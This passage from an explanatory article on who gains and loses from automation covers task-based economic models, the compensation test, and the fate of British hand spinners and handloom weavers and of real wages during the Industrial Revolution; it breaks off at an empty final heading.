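# Winners and losers from rapid technological change

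## How a richer economy can leave some people poorer

Technological change, the spread of new machines, software and production methods, has been the main source of rising living standards over the long run, and total employment has usually grown along with it. But the gains have seldom reached everyone at once. Hand spinners in eighteenth-century Britain and telephone operators in twentieth-century America lost work to machines while their countries grew richer. Economists have disagreed about such cases for two centuries. David Ricardo, the leading British economist of his day, changed his mind in 1821 and accepted that machinery could harm labourers.

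Automation means using machines or software to do tasks that people did before. A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because the work has ended. An incumbent is a worker who was already in an occupation when the new technology arrived, and a new entrant is someone who starts working, or joins the occupation, afterwards. The difference between incumbents and new entrants matters because a country can add jobs every year while few of the incumbents who lost their jobs ever get one of the new ones.

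### A thousand workers and a machine

Imagine an economy in which 1,000 people work, 100 of them as clerks on $40,000 a year. Firms buy a machine that does the clerks' work, and all 100 lose their jobs. Goods become cheaper, customers spend what they save on other things, and employers create 120 new jobs. Former clerks take 85 of them, 25 at their old pay and 60 at $30,000. New entrants take the other 35. The remaining 15 clerks stop working.

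| Group | People | Yearly change for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks who find work at the old pay | 25 | none | none |
| Clerks who find work at $30,000 | 60 | −$10,000 | −$600,000 |
| Clerks who stop working | 15 | −$40,000 | −$600,000 |
| Other workers, through cheaper goods | 900 | +$2,000 | +$1,800,000 |

The economy is richer by any ordinary measure, but three-quarters of the clerks are poorer. Employment rises from 1,000 to 1,020, or 2%. The clerks as a group lose $1.2 million a year, not counting what they save from lower prices, while the other 900 workers gain $1.8 million. The 35 new entrants also gain because they now earn a wage.

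The few losers each lose $16,000 on average, eight times what each of the 900 winners gains. Alan Manning observed in *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology* that workers displaced by machines tend to be concentrated and visible, while those who gain are mostly in old occupations scattered across the economy and may not connect their gains with the machines. The example also understates the clerks' losses because it has no gap between the old job and the new one. Studies that follow real displaced workers find losses that can last for years.

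The effect on the clerks depends on who gets the new jobs. If all 100 clerks had moved into new jobs at their old pay, leaving 20 for new entrants, nobody would have lost income. If new entrants had taken all 120 jobs, the clerks would have lost $4 million a year. Employment would have risen by 2% in both cases, so the total alone can't be used to distinguish them.

### Net employment and gross flows

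The net change in employment is the change in the total number of jobs. Gross flows are the numbers of jobs lost and jobs created, measured separately. In the example, the gross flows are 100 jobs lost and 120 created, and the net change is a gain of 20.

The net change in jobs is small compared with the number created and cut. Between September and December 2025, private employers in the United States added 7,838,000 jobs at workplaces that opened or grew and cut 7,245,000 at workplaces that closed or shrank, a net gain of 593,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private-sector job gains 7.8 million, losses 7.2 million* (2026). Employers in goods-producing industries, such as manufacturing and construction, created 1,280,000 jobs and cut 1,275,000, a net gain of just 5,000. In the previous quarter, private-sector gains were 363,000 lower and losses 389,000 higher, according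 to the Bureau's *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), so the private sector had a net loss of roughly 160,000 jobs.

Workers change jobs more often than jobs are created or eliminated, because someone who quits usually leaves a vacancy for somebody else to fill. In July 2026, American employers hired 5.1 million people and 5.1 million left their jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026).

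Much of this churn has nothing to do with machines. Workers leave for better offers, shops lose customers, and firms fail. These totals therefore don't show how many jobs automation ended. The quarterly figures also miss changes in the kind of work done at a single site. If a company drops ten clerks and hires ten programmers in the same building, the figures record no gain and no loss. They do show that an economy can lose millions of jobs in a quarter and still grow. Finding out whether the people who lost jobs are the ones who get the new ones takes data that follow individuals.

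### Tasks, machines and new work

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the most widely used explanation of why a machine that replaces workers can lead to more work elsewhere, and when it does not. It treats production as a range of tasks, each done by either labour or capital, meaning machines and software. The tasks in making a shirt include designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving, dyeing, keeping the accounts, selling and shipping.

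In one model of automation, tasks run from N−1 to N, ordered by how much better people are at them than machines. Up to a point I, machines can do the tasks, and firms use them because they cost less than workers. Beyond I, only people can do the work. Automation raises I, so machines take over tasks that people used to do. Inventing new tasks that only people can do raises N. In the simplest version of the model, where firms spend a fixed share of their costs on each task, workers' share of income is exactly N − I.

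When I moves, it affects demand for labour in two opposite ways. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour as machines take over tasks. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour as cheaper production increases output and incomes, and with them the need for people in tasks that machines cannot do. In the example, the loss of 100 clerical jobs is displacement, and the productivity effect begins with the $1.8 million that other workers can now spend. The productivity effect is not guaranteed to be larger than the displacement effect.

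In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the greater threat to workers comes not from brilliant machines but from "so-so technologies", which are just good enough to replace people and only a little cheaper. A machine that does a clerk's work at a tenth of the cost frees a lot of money for other spending, while one that does it at 95% of the cost displaces the same clerk and frees almost none. A supermarket's self-service till is an example of a so-so technology if all it does is shift the scanning from a cashier to the customer.

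The other counterweight is new work, meaning tasks and occupations that did not exist before. It raises demand for labour directly by widening the range of tasks workers do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Their nineteenth-century examples include engineers, machinists, conductors and managers. They also report that about half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed. That is roughly an upper limit on new work's contribution, since an occupation whose tasks have changed may be growing for some other reason.

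They also estimated that in the United States, over the three decades before 2019, the displacement of workers sped up and the creation of new work slowed considerably, which would help explain why total pay grew so slowly. They did not observe tasks moving between workers and machines, but inferred it from the changes in each industry's labour share that price shifts could not explain, counting falls as automation and rises as new work. Anything else that changes labour shares, such as a shift in employers' bargaining power, could therefore be miscounted as one or the other.

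The basic model has only one kind of labour, so it does not distinguish a 55-year-old clerk from a 22-year-old graduate. New work can restore the total demand for labour without employing any former clerks. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, splits workers into groups by skill, age or region and finds that automation can lower a displaced group's real wage (its pay adjusted for prices) when its members cannot move into other tasks and the cost savings are modest. Firms that buy automation equipment often go on to employ more people relative to their competitors, but Restrepo warns that this growth does not show what happened to workers overall. These firms may be taking customers from firms that did not buy the equipment and are now shrinking.

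### Why pay can stand still while output grows

A piece of accounting connects all this to pay. The total that employers pay for labour equals output multiplied by the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers; the rest goes to the owners of capital and land. Divide both sides by the number of workers and the result is

real wage = labour share × output per worker.

By definition, the average wage equals output per worker times the labour share, provided that the same price index adjusts both wages and output. In an economy where output per worker is $100,000 and the labour share is 60%, the average wage is $60,000. If automation raises output per worker by 20%, to $120,000, while the labour share falls to 50%, the average wage is still $60,000. Owners' income, meanwhile, rises by half, from $40,000 per worker to $60,000.

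When output per worker is $100,000 and the labour share is 60%, the average wage is $60,000. If the labour share falls to 50%, output per worker must rise by 20% to keep the average wage the same. Mediocre machines that raise output per worker by only 5% would leave the average wage at $52,500. With a 40% rise, the average wage would reach $70,000 and workers would be better off. A falling labour share shows that pay is growing more slowly than output per worker, but by itself it is weak evidence that workers are losing.

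The formula does not show how pay averaging $60,000 is distributed among workers. If programmers' total pay rises by as much as clerks' total pay falls, the average stays the same.

### When at least some workers must gain

The arithmetic allows for falling pay but does not show whether it is likely. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) finds that while the stock of machines stays fixed, automation reduces employment and the labour share and may reduce wages too. *Robot arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) looks at the long run, when firms can buy as many machines as they want, and finds that new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers.

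*An old result on automation and wages* (Digitopoly, 2019) points out that Herbert Simon gave a simpler version of their argument in a 1965 book. Simon's economy has one product, which people can either consume or use as capital. For example, a unit might sell for $1 and take 0.03 hours of labour at $20 an hour, which costs 60 cents, and 40 cents' worth of capital to make. A new machine then takes over a sixth of the labour and adds 5 cents to the cost of capital. At the old wage, a unit now costs 95 cents, 50 for labour and 45 for capital, so every firm wants to expand. The economy can make more capital but not more workers, so firms bid up the wage until the extra profit is gone, which happens at $22 an hour, 10% above the old wage.

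The argument depends on the price of capital. If the rush to buy machines pushes up the cost of capital by a fifth, the 45 cents become 54. That leaves 46 cents for 0.025 hours of labour, or $18.40 an hour, and workers end up worse off than before the invention. Simon himself saw that technical progress could lower real wages only if a scarcity of capital drove interest rates up sharply.

Caselli and Manning extended the logic to any number of goods and types of worker. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017), the longer discussion-paper version, assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output, markets are perfectly competitive, and the interest rate stays constant. It compares two settled economies, one with better technology than the other, and does not model the transition between them. Under these conditions, at least one type of worker must earn a higher real wage in the more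 advanced economy, whatever form the technology takes. The average real wage must also be higher if the price of investment goods, such as machines and buildings, does not rise relative to the price of consumer goods. Most data suggest that this relative price has been falling.

As in Simon's case, the gain goes to labour because it is the only input in fixed supply. Better technology raises output, so somebody gains. But new machines earn only what they add to production, and the owners of old machines cannot gain unless machines become more expensive.

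This result alone should give a clerk very little comfort. It guarantees a gain for only one type of worker, and Manning noted in his slides that the gainers "might be a very small group". Most workers could lose, and demand for some types of labour could disappear altogether, without contradicting the proof. Caselli and Manning also have a stronger finding that workers of every type gain when people can move freely between occupations. The pay gaps between occupations then stay constant, so all wages rise together. In support, Manning pointed to the United States between 1980 and 2012, where employment in particular occupations changed enormously but relative pay changed little.

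That evidence is about occupations, and an occupation can adjust without any of its current workers moving to another one. Caselli and Manning describe workers who choose an occupation at the start of their careers, and Manning remarks that entrants stop joining declining trades. If young people stop becoming clerks, the number of clerks falls and clerical pay holds up reasonably well, perhaps over twenty or thirty years. That adjustment does not turn a 55-year-old clerk into a programmer. A result can therefore hold for economies that have finished adjusting even if an entire generation of existing workers loses.

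The assumptions can also fail. If robots depended on some rare mineral, its owners could take the gains instead of workers. If new technology weakened competition and let firms raise their margins, wages could fall. If machines became perfect substitutes for people, labour would no longer be in fixed supply, and in the limit wages and prices would both go to zero, a case that Caselli and Manning say their method handles badly. The most serious dispute is over the interest rate. Caselli and Manning saw no clear reason why technology should raise it and treated the possibility as hypothetical. In a comment on the Digitopoly post, the economist Ben Moll wrote that he, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo could overturn the result by dropping the assumption that savers will supply any amount of capital at the going rate. The disagreement is over the empirical question of how much more savers want in return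 for funding more machines.

### The compensation test

If at least some people must gain, perhaps they could compensate those who lose. Caselli and Manning argue that taxing the winners and giving the money to the losers would let all workers gain, though they acknowledge that this may be politically difficult. The idea has a long history in economics.

In the 1930s Lionel Robbins argued that economists had no scientific way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Taken strictly, this meant they could approve only of changes that hurt nobody, known as Pareto improvements, and hardly any invention or reform meets that standard. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser standard, now called the compensation test. A change passes if the winners gain enough to pay the losers in full and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay.

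Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on imported grain. Repeal made bread cheaper but hurt landlords. An economist could show that the country gained enough to compensate the landlords, but whether they should get the money was "a political question", a phrase quoted in Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*.

The clerks' machine passes the test. A levy of about $1,333 on each of the 900 other workers would raise the $1.2 million that the clerks lost and leave each worker with about $667 of their gain. But moving money has a cost, because taxes change behaviour and somebody has to work out how much each clerk lost. The winners have $600,000 to spare, so if it costs more than 50 cents to deliver each dollar to a clerk, full compensation leaves the 900 worse off than before the machine. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, allowed for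 such costs. He wanted economists to judge a reform together with a compensation scheme, count any harm the scheme did to production, and reject the reform if the overall result was bad.

The test also has a technical flaw. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that when a change brings more of one good and less of another, both the change and its reversal can pass the test, so each situation counts as better than the other. Feldman describes this problem and later attempts to fix it, none of which he finds fully satisfactory.

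A simpler objection matters more to displaced workers. If the winners compensate the losers, the test is unnecessary because no one is worse off. If they don't, the 15 clerks who stopped working gain nothing from the fact that they could have been compensated. In a 2000 article on cost-benefit analysis, the economist Amartya Sen imagined telling a loser not to worry because full compensation was possible, even though no one intended to pay it. He concluded that such tests are "either redundant or unconvincing". They also count every dollar equally, so gains of $2,000 each for 20 people who kept their jobs cancel out a $40,000 loss for one former clerk.

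Kanbur (2005), in *Pareto's Revenge*, goes further and objects to letting one poor person's gain cancel out another's loss. He imagines two equally poor people and a reform that gives one of them 100 and takes 30 from the other, for a total gain of 70. A costlier version would give each of them 30, for a total of 60. He prefers the second, despite its smaller total. He also argues that people who stand to lose will resist, which uses up part of the gain. His position is hard to apply because almost any large change hurts somebody poor, so he proposes a permanent safety net that no one can fall below, instead of a special scheme for each disruption.

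Hicks was less sure that losers always deserve payment. He thought that whether to compensate them was a question of distribution, on which no general principle could win agreement. For inventions, he thought the argument that people should have allowed for the risk was probably decisive against compensation. But he was clear that most reforms had gone through amid a clash of interests and without compensation, and that in this way "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims".

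## Hand spinners and handloom weavers in Britain, 1770–1850

To make cloth, a spinner twists loose wool, cotton or flax into yarn, and a weaver crosses the yarn on a loom. In 1770 British workers did both by hand, mostly at home, and a single weaver could keep as many as ten spinners busy, according to the economic historian Joyce Burnette. Machines took over spinning first and made yarn so cheap that merchants wanted far more weavers, who prospered for a generation. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen 2017) argues that the weavers' high pay then made it worthwhile to develop the power loom, which ruined them.

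### The largest job outside farming

Women and children did almost all the spinning. A merchant supplied the fibre and paid for the yarn by the piece. A woman could spin through the winter and stop for the harvest. The pay was low. *Stranded Spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) describes it as a useful supplement to a family's income. A single woman could live on it but could hardly have raised children on it.

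Nobody counted Britain's hand spinners at the time, so historians estimate their number from yarn production. Humphries and Schneider compared Britain's supply of fibre with the amount one spinner could process, and found that the country may have needed more than 500,000 spinners by 1750 if all of them worked full time. Many worked only part of the year, so the number of people who earned something from spinning must have been higher. Schneider estimates that it was about 700,000 around 1770, or 8% of the British population, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article in the journal *Past & Present*. The historian Craig Muldrew had used contemporary writers' productivity figures, export values and household budgets to suggest perhaps 10% for England. On either figure, spinning was probably the largest source of employment outside farming.

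The machines that replaced these women improved quickly. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton by hand. Samuel Crompton's mule, a machine that spun many threads at once, cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780. A mule with 100 spindles took 1,000 hours around 1790, and power-assisted mules took 300 around 1795, according to figures from the historian S. D. Chapman cited in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Cotton was the easiest fibre to spin by machine. Mechanised spinning of wool and flax came later, which spread the losses over several decades.

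Workers saw the danger early, and some attacked spinning machines in the 1770s. A 1780 booklet proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers, possibly the first proposal for an automation tax. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire that year, but the government did nothing about it.

### What the parishes reported in 1834

Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider relies on more than 200 written sources. The agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and found that work for women was widely available and that women spun in more than half of the places he gave information about. Frederick Eden, who surveyed the condition of the poor in 1797, found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal.

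In 1834 a royal commission was investigating the Poor Law, the system under which each parish supported its own poor. Its survey drew replies from 1,563 parishes. Of these, 34% reported little or only irregular work for women and 19% reported seasonal work, with some parishes reporting both. Another 14% reported no work for women. Several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning, although the commission had not asked about it.

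Schneider also compared the places that both appear in Young's descriptions and replied to the commission in 1834. Around 1770, more than 40% of them had spinning, and work was scarce in only one. By the 1830s none reported any spinning, half reported little or irregular work for women, and more than a fifth reported seasonal work. Because the places are the same at both dates, the change cannot be explained by the commission having heard from poorer places than the ones Young visited.

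### Why so few spinners found factory jobs

Machines created far fewer jobs than they destroyed. In the 1851 census, less than 1% of the population worked in factory jobs that the new technology had directly created, and men and boys held more than half of those jobs. Schneider calculates that about 7.5% of the population would have needed to find other work.

Distance kept many hand spinners out of the mills, even though factory pay in the 1790s was probably about twice the long-run average for hand spinning. Hand spinners lived all over Britain, with large numbers in East Anglia and the West Country, while the first mills stood beside rivers in places such as the Peak District and south-western Lancashire. A farm labourer's wife in Norfolk could take a mill job only if her family moved, and the mill had little work for her husband. Mill owners struggled to find workers, and many of them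 used pauper apprentices, orphans with no family to keep them elsewhere. Later mills ran on steam and clustered in towns, so they did not replace the spinning work that villages had lost.

*Observations . . . on the Loss of Woollen Spinning*, a pamphlet of about 1794 reprinted by Fordham University, argued that the men and boys who combed wool might find other work. The wives and daughters of day labourers, it said, had to work at home, and without spinning they could earn nothing except when there was field work. It called telling a mother to put her small children to work where there was no wool "a mockery of misery".

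Between 1835 and 1837 the Poor Law Commission, which ran the reformed relief system, sent families to the manufacturing districts. Park (2008), in *Between a rock and a hard place*, considers the scheme a success for the families who stayed, since an equal number of friends and relatives followed them independently. Poor-rates, the local taxes that paid for relief, fell in the parishes the families had left, but no faster than elsewhere.

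When women lost their spinning work, most families had to manage on the husband's wage. Humphries and Schneider argue that this happened before men's pay had risen enough to support a household, so many families depended on parish relief. They see the loss of spinning as one origin of the male-breadwinner family, which other historians have explained as a choice households made once they could afford it. Schneider thinks the loss of spinning is also an important reason why women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

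### Was it mass unemployment?

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who won a Nobel prize in 2025, is one of many scholars who doubt that new machines have ever put large numbers of people out of work for long. These sceptics point out, for example, that people had similar fears in the 1960s and that unemployment in rich countries did not obviously rise. Mokyr and two co-authors wrote in 2015 that the problem with the early factories was the low quality of the work rather than a shortage of it, though they accepted that wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. Acemoglu and Johnson, who are much gloomier about the period, also write that Britain had no mass unemployment.

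Weaving can't have absorbed all the spinners displaced by machines across the country. By Allen's estimates, some 700,000 people were spinning in 1770, while the number of cotton handloom weavers grew by about 200,000 between 1780 and 1820. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond wrote in 1919 that workers stopped resisting spinning machines after the riots of 1779 because the growth of trade soon absorbed anyone the machines displaced. That may be a fair account of Lancashire, where many former spinners did take up weaving.

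Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "technological unemployment". *What is Technological Unemployment* (Küsters and Schneider, 2025) found that economists define the term differently. Some apply it to any occupation whose workers lose their jobs to a machine, while others look for a rise in the national unemployment rate, and few state how long the unemployment has to last. The hand spinners clearly fit the first definition, but there is no way to test whether they fit the second, because nobody was measuring that rate at the time.

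The parish replies record whether women in a place could find work, but not how many went without it or for how long. Grain farmers also needed less labour in these years, which must account for some of the shortage of work. The two losses made each other worse because women had spun in the months when farms did not need them. Nicola Verdon's *The rural labour market in the early nineteenth century* found that the 1834 answers on women's and children's work agree in some respects with studies based on other sources, such as farm account books, and conflict in others. The timing is also uncertain. An earlier version of Schneider's study, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), dates the first effects to the 1780s, but Eden, who covered fewer places than Young, saw little sign of trouble in 1797. Wool and flax spinners also lost their work later than cotton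 spinners did.

In their 1834 replies, parishes described a lack of work, which counts against some scholars' suggestion that women gave up paid work because they preferred housework or leisure. The case for a large, long-lasting loss of women's work is strong, but the number of women who were idle at any one time is unknown.

### The weavers' golden age

The mills that put hand spinners out of work needed weavers for their yarn. Weaving, like hand spinning, was a cottage trade. A manufacturer, then a kind of merchant, supplied the yarn, collected the cloth and paid by the piece. Plain weaving was quick to learn and took little money to start, and men, women and children all took it up.

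Allen's estimates for the cotton industry follow the trade up and down:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Share of cloth woven by power | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | – | – |
| 1792 | 95,000 | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 0% | a few hundred |
| 1812 | 208,000 | 1% | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 10% | about 14,000 |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 55% | 100,000 |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 71% | about 109,000 |
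| 1845 | 60,000 | 95% | 225,000 |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 97% | about 250,000 |

Allen checked contemporary reports of weavers' pay by calculating it from the price of cloth. He subtracted the cost of the yarn and the manufacturer's costs and income from the price of a standard piece, then multiplied the remainder by the number of pieces a good weaver could finish in a full week. A good handloom weaver made 100 picks (passes of the shuttle across the cloth) a minute while the loom was moving, but averaged 65 because setting up and mending broken threads took about a third of the day.

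In 1768 a weaver in Manchester earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage. Between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned on average about 35% more than building labourers, which was 93% more than they would have earned at the 1768 ratio. Allen calls this extra pay a rent, meaning income workers get because their skill has become scarce.

### Why high pay brought the power loom

Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew little about machinery, proposed a mechanical loom in 1784 and then built one that took two men to work. He spent about £30,000 on better versions, none of which made a profit. William Horrocks of Stockport began working on the problem in 1795 and succeeded with a loom he patented in 1802, which used a crank to drive its moving parts. It averaged only 35 picks a minute, little more than half the speed of a good handloom weaver.

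The slower power loom could still compete because a mill owner could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hire women to mind it for less than handloom weavers earned. It also needed Thomas Johnson's dressing machine, invented in 1803. Weavers had to stop to stiffen the warp, the lengthwise yarn, with flour paste. The dressing machine did this before the yarn went on the loom, so one weaver with an assistant could run two looms instead of one.

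Allen then estimated how fast a power loom had to run to be profitable. He used costs from a 1977 thesis by John Lyons for a steam-powered mill with 100 looms, which cost about £4,500 to build and equip. At golden-age rates of pay, a 29-yard piece of handwoven printer's cloth, a standard medium-grade cotton, sold for about 300 pence. Horrocks's loom would have made the same piece for 320 pence without a dressing machine. With one, a mill could match the handwoven price at 33 picks a minute, and Horrocks had reached 35.

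Allen next considered a hypothetical case in which weavers kept earning 70% of a building labourer's wage. The handwoven piece would then have sold for 245 pence, and a power loom with a dressing machine would have needed about 70 picks a minute to compete. Engineers took about twenty years to reach that speed, improving the looms while mills were already using them.

| Date | Loom | Average picks per minute |
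|---|---|---|
| – | Handloom with a good weaver | 65 |
| 1802 | Horrocks's loom | 35 |
| By about 1820 | Improved versions of Horrocks's loom | 65 |
| 1822 | Richard Roberts's loom | 76 |
| 1836 | Later designs | 100 |
| 1842 | Kenworthy and Bullough's loom | 130 |
| 1860 | Later designs | 200 |

Allen doubts that anyone would have paid for so much development without earning income from it, and concludes that without the golden age the power loom might never have been invented. He also cites Ulster, in the north of Ireland, as evidence. Weavers there made linen, and power looms needed only small changes to weave it. By the 1840s power looms had driven Britain's cotton handloom weavers out of business, but Ulster's manufacturers kept using hand weavers, who cost about a shilling a day. Wages rose after the Famine of the 1840s reduced the population, and in the 1850s the manufacturers began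 buying power looms.

The Ulster case is good evidence that low wages delay the use of an existing machine, but weaker evidence that they would have stopped anyone from developing it. For the second claim, Allen relies mostly on his cost model. He similarly argues that rising pay for women made the first spinning machines profitable. Humphries and Schneider dispute this because they find that hand spinners never earned as much as some contemporaries claimed.

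### When weavers' pay collapsed

Allen dates the collapse of weavers' pay to the 1820s, but Acemoglu and Johnson put much of it earlier. In the weekly averages they use, which the statistician G. H. Wood compiled in 1910, a handloom weaver earned 240 old pence (one pound) in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. After adjusting for prices, they find that weavers' pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

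Some of the difference probably arises because Allen and Wood measure different workers. Allen's reconstruction follows a good male weaver working full time on one kind of cloth, whose earnings would have held up longer than those of the average worker in Wood's series. Pay also fell at different times for different cloths. At Bolton the piece rate for muslin, a light, loosely woven cotton, was already dropping after 1800. Allen ends the golden age in 1817 and writes that the weavers' fortunes turned after the Battle of Waterloo in 1815, so the two accounts are closer than the headline dates suggest.

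Evidence on food supports the earlier date. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income would buy. The average across the four was 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–1825. The committee was responding to petitions from weavers, who had reason to exaggerate, but the Hammonds found that reports from people with no sympathy for the weavers described the same conditions.

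If pay had more than halved by 1820, the power loom can't be the whole explanation, because it wove only 1% of cotton cloth in 1812 and 10% in 1820. Meanwhile, the number of handloom weavers rose by 30% between 1806 and 1820. Newcomers could learn the skill quickly, so it was unlikely to stay scarce. The power loom's effect is much clearer after 1820, when its share of cloth rose to 55% in twelve years and hand weavers had to match its falling prices. Weavers tried to make up for the lost income by working longer hours. In the golden age they had reportedly worked four days a week, and by the 1830s they were working six, perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day.

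### Why weavers stayed

The number of handloom weavers stayed at about 240,000 from 1820 until 1831, long after the trade had stopped paying well. The historian David Landes attributed this to stubborn men who would not give up their independence for better-paid work under factory discipline. There is some truth in this, since a weaver at home set his own hours and worked beside his wife and children. E. P. Thompson wrote in *The Making of the English Working Class* that for such a man, entering a mill meant falling to the position of a servant, and that weavers held out until poverty left them no choice.

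Handloom weavers also had few other places to go. Until 1815 they earned more than factory workers, so joining or staying in the trade made sense. By the time the mills paid better, they had little room. Cotton factory employment grew by only 36,000 between 1806 and 1820, from 90,000 to 126,000, while there were 240,000 handloom weavers. Mill owners also preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control than skilled men. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that enclosure, which had turned common land into private farms, made it hard for weavers to return to working the land.

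No other trade expanded for the weavers as weaving had for the spinners. Spinning was already mechanised, so cheaper weaving created few jobs there. Clothing took up only a small part of most families' spending, so cheaper cloth left them little extra for other things. Pay across the economy was barely rising, and new industries such as the railways did not begin hiring on a large scale until the 1830s.

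Weavers left the trade in large numbers once other factory work grew. Wood counted 213,000 weavers in 1833, 135,000 in 1839 and 53,000 in 1847. These totals don't show how much of the decline came from weavers finding better work, from weavers dying or giving up, or from young people never entering the trade. By the middle of the century, building labourers in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as the remaining hand weavers, though the two groups had earned similar amounts around 1770.

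### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo watched much of this happen. In 1817 the economist John Barton wrote to him that machinery could reduce the demand for labour, and Ricardo rejected the argument. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". Two years later he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in which he said that his opinions on the subject had "undergone a considerable change".

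In the chapter's central example, a capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes to support workers. Each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine, and he ends the year with a machine and goods worth £7,500 each. After he takes his usual £2,000 out of the goods, only £5,500 is left to employ workers the next year, down from £13,000. His profit is unchanged, so he has no reason to regret the machine, but he can now support fewer than half as many workers. Ricardo concluded that workers were right to think that machinery was often against their interests.

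Acemoglu and Johnson believe that the handloom weavers helped to change Ricardo's mind. The weavers' protests peaked in 1818 and 1819, and from 1819 Ricardo sat on the parliamentary committee on the Poor Laws, which heard much evidence about people who could not live on their wages. The case is circumstantial, because nobody has found the moment when he changed his view. But he had already rejected Barton's reasoning in 1817, so events are a likelier cause than a new argument.

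Ricardo still warned governments against discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad, and a country that lost its capital would employ even fewer workers than one that put it into machines. He had made the invention sudden to keep his example simple. In practice, he expected employers to introduce machines gradually and pay for them out of new savings instead of money that had been supporting workers. Cheaper goods would also make it easier to save, and Mokyr and his co-authors read the chapter as predicting that demand for labour would eventually rise.

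## Wages, profits and machine-breaking in Britain, 1800–1850

Workers outside spinning and weaving also waited for the gains from machinery. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% while the average real wage rose by 12%, according to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, the German socialist whose book on the English working class appeared in 1845, just as the pattern was changing.

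| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

In Allen's figures, the worst years for workers were between 1800 and 1830, when output per worker grew faster than before but the average wage did not grow.

### Where the income went

Allen estimated total wages by multiplying the average wage by the number of workers, and total rent by multiplying average rent by the area of farmed land. He counted the rest of national income as profit. Labour's share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, then returned to 60% by around 1900. Capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%, while the landowners' share slowly declined. The profit rate, which is annual profit as a percentage of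 the capital stock, rose from near 10% to more than 20%.

Profit is estimated as what remains of total output after wages and rent, so any errors in those three figures affect it. It includes house rents and the rewards of running a business as well as the return on machines. Some business accounts support the general level of the estimates. The records of wool and worsted firms in the 1850s show profits of 12–16% on all their capital, about half of which was credit to customers. Allen reckons that this meant a return of more than 20% on buildings and equipment.

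### How capital caught up

Allen's explanation begins with inventions, which made workers more effective and so increased the capital they needed. He estimates that technical progress made each worker more effective by 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1801 and by 1.3% a year over the next three decades.

Suppose ten workers each use one unit of capital, which stands for a share of a mill, its machines and a nearby house. A new method doubles what each worker can do, but only if the worker has two units. Until somebody builds ten more units, there is work for only five people. The other five compete for those jobs, which keeps wages down, and the owners of the existing units can charge more for their use.

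Allen estimates that around 1810 a 10% change in the cost of labour relative to capital changed capital per worker by only about 2%. Most new jobs were in towns, where each worker needed some housing and drainage whatever the wage. Outside a few mechanised industries, employers also had little choice of equipment. In the 1760s, for example, weavers in England and India used similar looms, although English wages were much higher.

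The extra profits then financed the capital that had been lacking. Household budgets show that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen assumes that landlords and capitalists did all the saving. He estimates that landlords saved about 14% of their income and capitalists nearly 20%. Moving ten percentage points of national income from wages to profits therefore added about two points to the national saving rate. Investment rose from about 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. By mid-century the capital stock was growing as fast as the effective workforce, and from then on productivity gains raised wages.

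Allen concludes that wages could not have kept pace with output, because income had to shift to people who would invest it. This strong claim rests on one assumption, that workers would not have saved. Workers on stagnant pay saved nothing, but they might have saved some of their income if their pay had risen for forty years.

He tested the explanation by changing one thing at a time in a simulation. Without the faster technical progress, the economy did not grow and inequality did not change. Without the growth in population, wages rose almost in step with output, because investors no longer had to equip and house so many new workers. But after 1860 wages rose even though the population grew as fast as before, so the simulation does not confirm Thomas Malthus's theory that rising population would always drag wages back to subsistence.

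The simulation also matched the timing of the pause and the recovery. Allen had set it up to match the income shares of 1770 and 1860 and the actual growth of output, so only the path of wages and profits between those dates was a test. He takes the fit as a sign that bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the tariffs on grain, which other historians have blamed for low real wages, were incidental. But they could still have mattered, even though the model fits without them.

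### Did workers really fall behind?

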